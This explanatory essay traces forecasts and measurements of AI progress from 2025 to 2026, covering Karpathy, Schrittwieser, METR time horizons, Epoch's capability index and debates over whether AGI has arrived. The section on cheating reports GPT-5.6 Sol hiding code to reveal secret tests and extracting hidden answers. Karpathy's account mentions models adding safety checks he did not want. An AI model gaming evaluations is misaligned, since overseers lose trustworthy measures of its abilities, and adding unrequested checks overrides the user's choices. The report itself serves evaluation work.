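### Karpathy's decade of agents

In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gave an interview to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, titled *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. People in the industry had called 2025 the year of agents, but Karpathy thought this would be the decade of agents. Roytburg (2025) reported in Fortune that the interview shocked the tech world.

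Karpathy used agents every day and found them extremely impressive. But he thought an agent should be like an employee or an intern, and by that standard, he said, "they just don't work". They couldn't remember what someone had told them, they were poor at using a computer, and they lacked intelligence in ways he expected to take about ten years to fix. His estimate was an intuition, formed after some 15 years of watching people make predictions about AI. He thought all of these problems could be solved.

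His best evidence came from a project he had just finished, nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code for building a simple version of ChatGPT. He had written his own routine for synchronizing eight processors, and the models kept trying to replace it with the standard one. They also added safety checks he didn't want and used outdated functions. He found agents "not net useful" for the core of the project, and preferred to type the first few letters of a line and let the AI complete it. But agents did help with routine code and with rewriting one part in Rust, a language he didn't know well. For that part, he already had a working version in another language and tests to check the new one.

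This fits the developer trial, in which AI slowed people down most on the work they knew best. Karpathy said that models were bad at code nobody had written before, and that AI research consists largely of such code, so he expected AI to take longer to automate its own development than many forecasters did. That forecast has held up poorly. By November 2026, METR thought that AI's contribution probably explained most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic.

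Some of the disagreement about agents was about what the word means. The developer Simon Willison (2025) had accepted 2025 as the year of agents a day before he heard the interview, and noticed that Karpathy was using a different definition. Agents had clearly arrived if the word means models that use tools over many steps, but not if an agent has to be able to replace an employee.

Patel also asked whether task length was a good measure of progress. Karpathy was tempted to reject the question, because he sees AI as a continuation of computing, and nobody has a single measure of progress in computing since the 1970s. He preferred to look at how much economically valuable work AI could do at a human level. In a call centre, for instance, he expected AI to take about 80% of the work at first, with people handling the rest and each supervising several AIs. AI's share of the work could therefore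 grow very large without there being a date on which AI replaced the job.

### Schrittwieser's reply

Companies have since replaced every model behind these doubts. Julian Schrittwieser had argued in September 2025 that people should expect this. He works at Anthropic and previously worked at Google DeepMind on AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. His essay, *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*, compares the public discussion of AI to the first weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic. Cases were still few but doubling fast, and many politicians and journalists judged the danger by the current number of cases instead of the growth rate. If cases double every three days, a thousand become about a million in a month.

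Schrittwieser thinks critics of AI make the same mistake. They see that a model makes errors when it writes a program, and conclude that AI will never do the job well, although a few years earlier it couldn't do the job at all. Or they compare two successive models, notice little difference and announce a plateau. Both are judgements from a snapshot, and neither tells us about the slope. He then makes three forecasts:

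| Date | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | Models can work autonomously for a full working day of eight hours |
| End of 2026 | At least one model matches human experts across many industries |
| End of 2027 | Models frequently outperform experts on many tasks |

Anthropic sells AI, so it benefits if people expect AI to improve quickly. Schrittwieser's employment is a reason to check his argument carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong, and he relies on public measurements that anyone can examine. The argument runs roughly as follows:

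1. The horizon of the best models has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and the models released since METR's March paper have kept up with that trend or beaten it.
2. A trend with this record will probably continue for another year or two.
3. So the best models will have a horizon of about eight hours by mid-2026.
4. A model with an eight-hour horizon can work on its own for a full working day.
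5. Models are improving in a similar way across other industries, so they will match experts there and then surpass them.

Schrittwieser's first forecast depends on a step he doesn't spell out, from an eight-hour horizon to a full day of autonomous work. For other industries, he relies on GDPval, OpenAI's comparison of AI with professionals in dozens of occupations.

His last forecast, for 2027, is less bold than it sounds. If a model matches experts on average, and the two rarely tie, it already produces the better work about half the time. A model that meets his 2026 forecast would therefore nearly meet the 2027 one. "Many" and "frequently" are also vague enough that people could disagree about whether he was right.

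### What justifies extending a trend?

The comparison with Covid makes the doubling in AI look better understood than it is. Epidemiologists expected the pandemic's early growth to continue because they knew what caused it. Each infected person infected several others, and this would go on until people changed their behaviour or the virus ran out of people to infect. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* uses epidemics to argue that the best way to predict how long a trend will last is to understand the process behind it. The process behind AI progress is not as simple. It depends on money, chips, data and researchers' ideas, and nobody has a formula that derives a seven-month doubling from these.

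Without such a formula, we can still use the record of the trend. One rough rule is that if we know nothing about when something will end, we should expect it to last about as long again as it has lasted already. To put this more exactly, suppose that we are equally likely to be looking at a trend at any point in its life. If it has lasted for a time T, the chance that it will last for at least a further time t is

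P = T / (T + t)

About 6.6 years passed between GPT-2 in early 2019 and Schrittwieser's essay, so the rule gives the trend a 90% chance of lasting until mid-2026, an 84% chance of lasting until the end of that year and a 75% chance of lasting until the end of 2027. We shouldn't take these numbers too literally, because we know something about the causes, and people tend to notice a trend when it is unusually steep. But they show why a forecast for the next nine months needs much less support than one for the 2030s.

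The first forecast also required fewer than two more doublings, from GPT-5's horizon to eight hours, when METR's chart already showed about 12. If the doubling time had suddenly lengthened from seven months to ten, the best models would have reached eight hours about five months later than on the old trend. To think the forecast badly wrong, a sceptic would have had to expect growth to stop abruptly.

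Exponential growth always ends, usually by levelling off in an S-curve. This is the usual objection to extrapolating from the curve, but it doesn't tell us when the levelling-off will start. METR explains that when researchers fit an S-curve using only its early part, small changes in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling. Astral Codex Ten describes a team from the Wharton business school that fitted an S-curve to METR's data in early 2026. The next model released departed from the path the team had thought likely.

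The data can't rule out a slowdown either. The reanalysis *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* finds that four growth curves fit METR's results equally well, including one that levels off and one that speeds up. Their long-range forecasts are very different. Steady doubling would bring a 125-year horizon between mid-2031 and late 2033, while a faster curve could bring it as early as mid-2028. The forecasts should differ much less over nine months.

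The trend held up well. METR (2026) found that growth during 2025 was consistent with the historical rate. In its January note on the limits of the method, METR estimated a rise of about sixfold in the nine months since the March paper, compared with the roughly 2.4-fold rise that a seven-month doubling time would have produced. Schrittwieser was right to expect the trend to continue for at least that long.

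### From an eight-hour horizon to a full day's work

Even if the trend continues, it doesn't show that "models can work autonomously for full days". A horizon is measured in human hours, so the forecast only makes sense if it means that an agent can do a day's worth of human work without help. A 50% horizon is a low standard for that. Someone who gave the agent one eight-hour task every working day would expect two or three failures a week, and would have to check all five results to find them.

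A stricter standard changes the date a great deal. METR put GPT-5's horizon at 80% success at about 25 minutes, and tdko's thread gives a range of eight to 65 minutes. METR finds that the 80% horizon grows at about the same rate as the 50% horizon. Starting from GPT-5 in August 2025, the best models would then reach eight hours on these dates:

| Doubling time | Eight hours at 50% success | Eight hours at 80% success |
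|---|---|---|
| 7 months | August 2026 | Early 2028 |
| 6 months | July 2026 | September 2027 |
| 4 months | March 2026 | January 2027 |

Schrittwieser's forecast of mid-2026 fits a 50% success rate and a doubling time of about six months, slightly faster than the long-run trend. At the same doubling time, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time would arrive more than a year later, and many employers would want a higher success rate than that.

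The 80% column may itself be too optimistic. The reanalysis estimates that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because the method ignores how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. An agent with an 80% chance on a typical half-hour task may fail far more than a fifth of all half-hour tasks, because some are much harder. Correcting for this would make the early-2028 date about two years later.

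A pass on METR's tasks also doesn't mean that the work is ready to use, as the 15 unusable attempts showed, and most jobs are messier than those tasks. So Schrittwieser had a good argument that the 50% horizon would reach eight hours around when he predicted, but a much weaker one that companies would be able to leave agents alone for a day. METR measured a horizon above eight hours in early 2026, but that alone doesn't show whether agents could do a day's work unattended.

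### The strongest doubt in 2025, and the answer to it

Newport's account of training and METR's review of the agent's code together make a better sceptical argument than either the GPT-5 launch or the slowdown alone. Companies increasingly train models on tasks that a program can check, and METR measures progress on the same kind of task. If training mostly improves performance on checkable tasks, METR's chart could keep rising for years while AI became only slightly more useful, because most jobs also depend on things that no program can check. Schrittwieser could then be right about the slope of the chart but wrong about how much AI would change the world.

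Believers in the trend can answer, as Todd later did, that a fixed gap between test scores and useful work only causes a delay. If an agent needs a horizon ten times the length of a task before its work on that task is usable, the delay is about two years at a seven-month doubling, or 13 months at a four-month doubling. The sceptical argument succeeds only if the gap keeps growing.

In 2025 the evidence on that point slightly favoured the believers. Kwa and colleagues had found no widening gap in performance between tidier and messier tasks, but a program scored nearly all of those tasks. METR's reviewers saw agents make partial progress on documentation and code quality. They thought agents might be improving at these as fast as at the core code, though they were still worse at them. The reviewers had tested only one model, so they couldn't measure the rate of improvement.

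The developer experiments come closer, because METR ran them twice and measured time saved on real work. In early 2025, AI lengthened the first group's tasks by 19%. In the later experiment, it shortened tasks by 18% for the ten developers who returned. The two confidence intervals overlap slightly, and the developers who returned may differ from those who didn't. But the change is in the direction the believers expected, and it was probably larger than measured, because developers kept some tasks out of the experiment that they wanted to use AI for.

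## A faster trend and a test that ran out of hard tasks (November 2025 to May 2026)

In November 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a version of GPT-5 built for programming. METR estimated its time horizon at two hours and 42 minutes, which it judged to be on trend. A few days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, and METR first estimated its time horizon at four hours and 49 minutes.

Over the following weeks, many programmers went from asking AI for code one piece at a time to describing a whole project to an agent and checking the result. In October, for example, Karpathy still preferred autocomplete to agents for the core of his own project. In January he wrote on X that he had produced about 80% of his code by hand and with autocomplete in November, but that agents were writing about 80% of it by December.

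A change of habit is better evidence than an opinion, because people rarely hand their own work to a tool they think will spoil it. But a change of habit doesn't measure the time saved. The developers in METR's first trial were also free to work without AI, and they mostly chose to use it even though it slowed them down.

By March 2026, agents had produced larger pieces of software. Cotra mentions a web browser, a C compiler and a port of a giant game, each of which would take a person many weeks or months. The results weren't perfect, and the tasks were unusually well specified. For example, a programmer can check a new C compiler against the rules of the language and against working compilers.

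This could have happened without any change in the trend, because even at a steady doubling time, agents eventually become able to finish pieces of work large enough to be worth delegating. For many programmers, that point seems to have come with Opus 4.5. Progress may also have sped up, but METR's measurements were about to become much less precise.

### More tasks, and a shorter doubling time

METR's original suite had only 14 tasks that take people eight hours or more, too few to measure models with horizons of several hours. In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which has 31 of these long tasks and 228 tasks in total, up from 170. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, mostly because the old versions were confusing, had scoring errors or were easy to cheat on.

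The larger suite narrowed the margins of error. Opus 4.5's horizon rose slightly, from 289 minutes to 320, while the top of its 95% interval fell from 21 hours to 12. METR had also moved to new testing software, but the same models had similar horizons on the old and new software.

The long-run trend was the same as before. The recent trend was steeper:

| Models released | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite | Growth per year, new suite |
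|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

METR didn't retest the three oldest models, so the first row uses their old horizons in both columns. In the second row, the doubling time fell because the new suite lowered the estimates for older models and raised those for newer ones. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, to about three and a half hours. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, so the two suites don't measure quite the same thing.

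People had completed only five of the 31 long tasks under timed conditions, so the other 26 lengths are estimates. Because only recent models can do the long tasks, an error in those lengths alone would change the slope of the trend, while an error that affected every task equally would not. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled about 6.5 times in 32 months, or once every five months. If the long tasks take half as long as METR estimated, and Opus 4.5's horizon should also be halved, there would have been 5.5 doublings, or one every six months, which is still faster than the long-run trend.

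ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis treating the human times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves changed much more. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may also have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested. If so, their faster times would make the hard tasks look shorter than they should, and METR would have underestimated recent growth.

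### Running out of hard tasks

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR first estimated the model's horizon at about 14 and a half hours. The result turned the mood in the technology world "from feverish to panicked", according to Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026). In early March METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered the estimate to about 12 hours. The journalist Derek Thompson, who used the February figure, thinks that a measure loses precision as it becomes a popular meme.

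The correction was small compared with the 95% interval, which ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs many tasks on which the model usually fails. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks in the suite that were longer than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once, including four reliably, and never solved the other five. METR calculates its intervals by randomly redrawing the tasks and attempts many times and refitting the curve each time. A draw that leaves out most of those five tasks produces a very long horizon.

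We can't tell how fast the trend is from a single model with an interval this wide. GPT-5 had a horizon of three and a half hours in August 2025. Starting from there, the horizon would have reached about seven hours by the time Anthropic released Opus 4.6 if it doubled every 196 days, nine hours if it doubled every 131 days, and 15 hours if it doubled every 89 days. All three are well inside the interval.

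In April, Timothy B. Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's chart might soon be obsolete. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours and an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. It also noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

METR's data support Schrittwieser's 2025 forecast that models would manage eight-hour tasks by the middle of 2026. Opus 4.6's best estimate in February was above eight hours, though its interval also included shorter horizons. Mythos Preview's entire interval is above eight hours. So the 50% horizon reached eight hours on time or a few months early, but nobody can say how far past that the best models had gone.

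Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objected that METR's tasks had run out only at the 50% success standard, which he calls arbitrary, and that the suite had plenty of room left at 80% or 95%. He is right, and the gap between the standards had widened. In the original study, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. In February, METR put Opus 4.6's 80% horizon at about an hour, 14 times shorter than the 50% figure it gave at the time. On the fitted curve, a model with those two horizons has a 58% chance of completing an eight-hour task but still fails one 15-minute task in ten.

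Part of that gap arises because successes on very long tasks flatten METR's fitted curve. Marcus's broader objection is that the chart covers only software and leaves out reliability. That is a good reason not to apply the "16 hours" figure to most work, but it isn't evidence against the growth, since METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80% success.

Longer tasks are difficult to write. They also pose a conceptual problem, because many projects that take months may really be collections of tasks that take a few weeks or less. Cotra points out that nobody can usefully divide an hour of debugging among several people, because each step depends on the ones before it. But with a month-long project, a team can write a plan, split up the work and finish much sooner than one person could.

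If so, agents that reliably complete 80-hour tasks might be able to make progress on projects of any size, with some dividing up the work and others doing it. Horizons measured in one person's time could then rise sharply without a matching rise in ability. Cotra doubts that this would work fully, because splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. A colleague suggested measuring how long a large team would need, rather than one person. By March, Cotra guessed that the horizon on tasks like METR's would pass 100 hours by the end of 2026, if anyone could measure it.

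### Cheating, and models without an estimate

A second problem, cheating, became serious in June, when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model cheats when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

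The model's horizon depends almost entirely on how METR treats those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

None of the three rules is satisfactory. Counting every cheat as a failure can make a model look too weak, because it may cheat on tasks it could have done honestly. Counting cheats as successes gives it credit for work it didn't do. Discarding them leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval under that rule stretches to more than five working years. METR doesn't consider any of the figures a robust measurement.

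Cheating had also affected the result of an earlier model, GPT-5.4. Gala Smith of gentic.news reported that its time horizon was about 5.7 hours when cheating counted as failure and 13 hours when it was allowed. The choice of rule changed GPT-5.4's result by a factor of a little over two, compared with more than 20 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models, based on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* likewise put the 11.3-hour figure roughly level with Opus 4.6 and below Mythos. METR's conclusion is a sensible guess about one model, but it isn't evidence that the trend continued, because it depends on that assumption.

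Anthropic's next model, Claude Mythos 5, raised a similar difficulty. In June METR (2026) ran it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to find out quickly what it couldn't do. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved before, and METR couldn't put an upper limit on its abilities. METR did see the model sometimes misread subtle instructions, and in an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information.

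METR called the results consistent with a model roughly on trend. They were also consistent with a model well above the trend, because the test couldn't put an upper limit on the model's ability. But METR also had a little evidence from Anthropic that pointed to ordinary progress.

By the summer, METR's page of estimates gave no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and its reports on Mythos 5 and the later Mythos 5.2 describe their abilities in words. METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. It based this judgment mainly on one task, about training a small language model quickly, and on what Anthropic told it. A full evaluation takes about 1,000 runs and one to two weeks, people have to review suspected cheating, and METR publishes a figure only if it is confident in it, so a missing estimate doesn't mean that a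 model did badly.

The original chart effectively ended with Mythos Preview in May, and METR had no replacement until Kinniment and colleagues published their update in November.

### Did the slope change?

The doubling times in METR's January table get shorter as the starting date gets later. Progress may have sped up, but the pattern could also be due to chance, since the periods that start later contain fewer models. A second measure of progress helps to distinguish between these explanations.

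The research group Epoch AI maintains one, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which merges many benchmarks into a single scale. It uses item-response theory, a method that examiners developed to compare students who sat different tests. In a standard form of the method, a model's expected score on a test is

score = σ(a × (θ − b))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the test, a is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is the same S-shaped function that METR uses. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty is expected to score 50%. Fitting all the abilities and difficulties together puts models on one scale even if they never took the same test. Suppose an old model took only an easy test and a new model took only a hard one, but a third model took both. The third model's two scores tell us how much harder the second test is, and so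 how far apart the other two models are.

This makes old and new benchmark scores comparable, and Epoch can add a harder benchmark when an old one becomes too easy. But the units have no everyday meaning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores about 130 and GPT-5 about 150, and we can't tell from the 20-point difference what GPT-5 can do that Claude 3.5 Sonnet can't. As Nguyen and Fithian explain, METR measures ability by how long tasks take humans, which is easy to interpret. Epoch gave that up in the ECI so that it could combine many kinds of test.

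Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared how well eight curves fit four measures: the ECI, METR's horizons on a logarithmic scale, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The simplest curve was a straight line, which for METR's horizons means a constant doubling time. Two others allowed the pace to change, one at a particular date and the other between reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and all other models. The remaining five bent upwards, ranging from a very gentle acceleration to a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date.

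A flexible curve nearly always fits past data better than a straight line, so Epoch compared them on prediction. It fitted each curve to the data up to some date, measured how well it predicted the next six months, and repeated this with later dates. Other curves predicted better than the straight line on the ECI, METR's horizons and the mathematics index. The best across these three was the pair of separate lines, with reasoning models starting with a jump and then improving two to three times as fast as the others. The general result held under four ways of choosing which models to include.

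On WeirdML, however, the straight line fit best. Models get only five attempts at each WeirdML problem and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that recent training hasn't focused on such conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. The three measures that did show faster progress consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Epoch's finding is therefore good evidence of faster progress on checkable work. It doesn't show whether AI's other abilities sped up too, so Newport's worry about narrow gains could still be right.

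The date of the change is also unclear. When we fit two straight segments to METR's horizons, the bend falls around April 2024. When we repeatedly drop a random fifth of the models and refit, half of the bends fall between late February and early May of that year, though a few fall as early as the start of 2023. OpenAI didn't release o1-preview, the first reasoning model, until September 2024, and several earlier, non-reasoning models are already on the faster line.

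This counts against the simplest explanation, that reasoning models alone caused the speed-up. Another possibility is that companies were using reinforcement learning on checkable tasks before they released models that reason at length. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was unusually good at software for a model of its type, which fits this explanation. Epoch notes that longer reasoning, heavier reinforcement learning and the use of more computing power when answering all arrived within a few months of each other. There are too few leading models to separate their effects. By either date, the trend had sped up well before programmers began to delegate whole projects in the winter of 2025.

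### Is the scale itself bent?

An apparent change of pace could also come from the scale on which METR measures ability. In their October 2026 reanalysis, which found that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes of human time, Nguyen and Fithian used the formula

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log₂ t)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, α is the model's ability, and β is a slope that all the models share. METR's usual method takes f to be a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian let it be any smooth curve that never falls, and estimated its shape from the results of all 26 models together.

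They then fitted the models on four fifths of METR's 79 families of related tasks and predicted the results on the remaining fifth. Their version did better on all 12 measures of accuracy, although the two methods give almost the same success rates for the strongest AI systems.

The flat stretch might seem to explain the acceleration, because if its tasks are all about equally hard, a small gain in ability would greatly lengthen a model's horizon on METR's chart. The best models crossed that stretch in 2024, when horizons rose from about four minutes for Claude 3 Opus in March to 39 minutes for o1 in December.

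But this doesn't explain the faster trend since 2024, because the trend also appears in the abilities that Nguyen and Fithian estimated directly. Those estimates match METR's published horizons almost exactly, with an R² of 0.996. Because METR assumed a straight line, its chart follows ability more closely than it follows true horizons.

The critique matters more for longer tasks that METR may add later. Its current tasks go up to about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising steadily with length beyond that. If difficulty levels off again between, say, one week and one month, models will cross that range quickly and their ability will seem to leap. If difficulty rises steeply instead, their ability will seem to plateau. Nguyen and Fithian recommend checking how difficulty changes with length whenever METR adds longer tasks.

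Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, goes further and argues that no measure of AI has the equal units that such claims need. One degree Celsius is always the same increase in temperature, but one more point on a benchmark, or one more doubling of the horizon, need not always be the same increase in ability. He concludes that "AI is accelerating" has no definite meaning. This is a strong objection to claims about capability in general, but it doesn't apply to the narrower claim about task length, because hours are equal units. We can ask how quickly the length of the software tasks that AI can do is growing without deciding how much ability each doubling adds.

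### How much computing power the agent may use

The measured slope also depends on how long testers let the agent keep trying. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied this by varying the limit on tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. This limit caps the computing power an agent can use on each attempt. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the number of tokens needed for a task rises roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week's work.

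A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. One of AISI's simulated cyberattacks takes a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens. A tester who set a lower limit would have recorded a failure and might have concluded that the models lacked the skill.

Newer models also gain more than older ones from a larger token budget, so the limit affects the measured rate of progress as well as the measured time horizons. On AISI's cybersecurity tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the 80% horizon of the best models from about two hours to 14. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. That difference would shorten a doubling time of eight months to five.

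AISI's earlier estimate that cyber horizons double every 4.7 months came from tests with the smaller budget, so it probably understated how fast the models' abilities were growing. METR's trend may be less affected, because METR checks whether each model had enough tokens. A larger budget also doesn't help on every task. On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, every model levelled off within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra computing power helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

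The slope varies with the budget, so the right budget to use depends on the purpose. An employer needs to know the horizon when the AI costs less than a person's wages. A government preparing for cyberattacks needs to know the horizon that a well-funded attacker could afford, which is both longer and growing faster, according to AISI's figures.

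## Claims that AGI or superintelligence has arrived (2026)

While METR was running out of tasks hard enough to test the best models, other people argued that AI had already crossed a threshold, though they disagreed about which one. In February four academics argued that AGI had arrived, and soon afterwards Noah Smith argued that superintelligence had. Two chief executives spoke of a "singularity" in the summer, and in September two more executives said that AI had reached AGI.

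### The essay in *Nature*

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that it does. They take general intelligence to mean the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. This requires breadth, or ability in several domains such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning, and depth, or strong performance within each domain. They decide how much of each is enough by looking at clear cases, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't.

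Erika Johnson, writing for UC San Diego, where the four work, explains what they don't require. A generally intelligent system may make mistakes, lack some skills and work quite differently from a brain, and it needn't be superintelligent. Because they see no sharp line between having general intelligence and lacking it, they look at three levels of evidence:

| Level | Examples of evidence | Their verdict on the best models |
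|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Basic literacy, adequate conversation | Met |
| Expert | Olympiad gold medals, PhD-level problems in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Met |
| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs | Not required, since few humans would meet it |

Their argument then runs roughly like this:

1. Humans have general intelligence.
2. We recognise it in other people from their conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads.
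3. We should judge machines in the same way.
4. The best models already do more than we would ask of a person.
5. So the best models have general intelligence.

Most of the dispute is about the third step. Chen and colleagues think sceptics hold machines to a double standard. Industry leaders, for instance, ask for perfect reliability, instant learning or revolutionary discoveries, which nobody demands of an individual human.

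Sceptics also tend to replace a test once a machine passes it. In March 2025, other researchers at UC San Diego ran a Turing test, in which a judge exchanges text with a human and a machine and has to tell which is which. The judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, interviewed for Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, calls the Turing test a test of human gullibility. He grants that it has been "a bit of a moving benchmark", because what it takes to convince people changes.

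Changing the standard is sometimes fair. If a machine can pass a test without the ability people wanted to detect, they should find a better test. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus give the example of Eugene Goostman, a much simpler chatbot that reportedly passed the Turing test by exploiting superficial cues and inexpert judges. Critics are unfairly moving the standard only if they would reject any result.

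Chen and colleagues answer several objections by pointing to a person, or an imagined being, with the same limitation. They argue that a model that acts only when prompted can still be intelligent, as the Oracle of Delphi would be if its answers were accurate. Models need far more examples than children do, but a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a year. Models have no bodies, but Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesized speech.

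Will Conner, a commenter on Daily Nous, found these answers hasty. General intelligence might require a system to form new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursue them adaptively, and a being could be intelligent in some sense without doing that. The chess example is also weak because the slow learner, though equally good at chess, will probably do worse than the other master at a game neither has played. A new job involves many unfamiliar tasks, so an employer would notice this limitation.

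### Objections to the essay

Some critics think that good performance is weaker evidence of intelligence when it comes from a machine. In *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) argues that people and language models are not comparable black boxes. Nobody fully understands how a human mind works, but engineers built the models and know that they predict text one token at a time. On this view, that mechanism explains what the models write, so we needn't suppose that they are also intelligent.

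The explanation that a model predicts tokens leaves out how it finds the ones that complete a correct proof, and Leon Bergen, one of the four, says that researchers lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged. Vannacci also proposes a standard that no machine could meet. It requires behaviour that a system's known generative mechanism can't fully account for, but the mechanism of any machine we understood completely would account for everything it did.

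In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, published in Catholic World Report, the philosopher Edward Feser compares the models to stage magicians, whose methods can only imitate magic. He also thinks Chen and colleagues' definition is circular, because a "cognitive" task usually means one that requires intelligence. They can avoid this by listing the tasks, which they largely do. No level of performance could refute the comparison with magicians, so it has no bearing on how much of a person's work a model can do.

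Quattrociocchi and colleagues make a more practical case, arguing that the essay confuses good test results with the flexible and reliable competence that AGI used to mean. Their most specific evidence comes from a comparison in which people and models rated the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. The final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people frequently lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, while models tended to give a confident verdict. A model that agrees with people on easy cases can therefore still be much less valuable than a person who knows when to stop and ask.

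Other parts of their case are now out of date. They wrote that models struggled with long chains of reasoning, and that AI mostly solved open mathematical problems by recombining existing techniques, sometimes on problems that were merely obscure. In May 2026, METR measured a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and later that year AI solved well-known open problems.

They also accuse Chen and colleagues of redefining AGI, and the history of the term partly supports them. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) recounts how a group of researchers chose the term as a book title in 2002. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested it. By then people were calling chess programs and spam filters "artificial intelligence", and the group wanted a name for the field's original goal, a machine with the whole of human intelligence. They didn't know that the physicist Mark Gubrud had used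 the phrase in 1997.

The original idea was ambitious, but it didn't specify how capable a system had to be to qualify. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. A system can have that ability to any degree. Critics can fairly complain that the essay asks for less than the founders hoped for, but they can't point to an original threshold that the models have failed to meet.

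The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) criticises the essay's shift from "general intelligence" to "AGI". People often use AGI interchangeably with superintelligence, and the term brings to mind C-3PO and Commander Data, so a modest claim about broad competence sounds much bigger than it is. Chen, on the other side of the debate, similarly complains that sceptics reject general intelligence because they are thinking of superintelligence.

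### Smith's argument from combined abilities

Noah Smith's essay, which Asia Times republished, deliberately makes the larger claim that superintelligence has arrived. A century ago, he writes, people would have counted fast calculation and a good memory as intelligence. Once computers far surpassed us at both, we began to use the word for whatever machines still couldn't do, such as holding a conversation or recognising a pattern in someone's argument. Language models can now do much of that too, and they still have the computer's speed and memory. Smith suggests that they may be a "last mile" in building superhuman intelligence.

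His argument has these steps:

1. AI handles language, concepts and patterns about as well as people do.
2. Computers far exceed people in speed, memory and the breadth of what they can hold.
3. AI has both sets of abilities at once.
4. So AI can do mental work that no person can do.
5. So AI is superintelligent.

The first four steps are plausible for a great deal of work. Smith cites a project in which OpenAI connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory run by the company Ginkgo. The system proposed experiments, learned from the results and cut the cost of producing a protein by 40%. It tested 6,000 combinations per round. A human researcher might test 20 to 30 in a good month, so one round would take one person about 20 years.

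An AI's breadth of knowledge can help as much as its speed. Few people know enough disciplines to say whether an idea from one exists in others under a different name. A theoretical physicist who commented on Noahpinion asks GPT this and gets a list of fields and names.

Only the fifth step depends on what "superintelligent" means. That step follows if the word covers anything that can do important mental work no human can do. Under Bostrom's definition, the step also needs the premise that speed and memory lift human-level reasoning far above the human level in virtually every field. Bostrom's 2014 book allows an intellect to be superintelligent through speed alone, but only if it can do everything a human intellect can do.

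To see where the extra premise fails, suppose that a model has a 1% chance of finding a good answer on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one good answer in n attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − 0.01)^n

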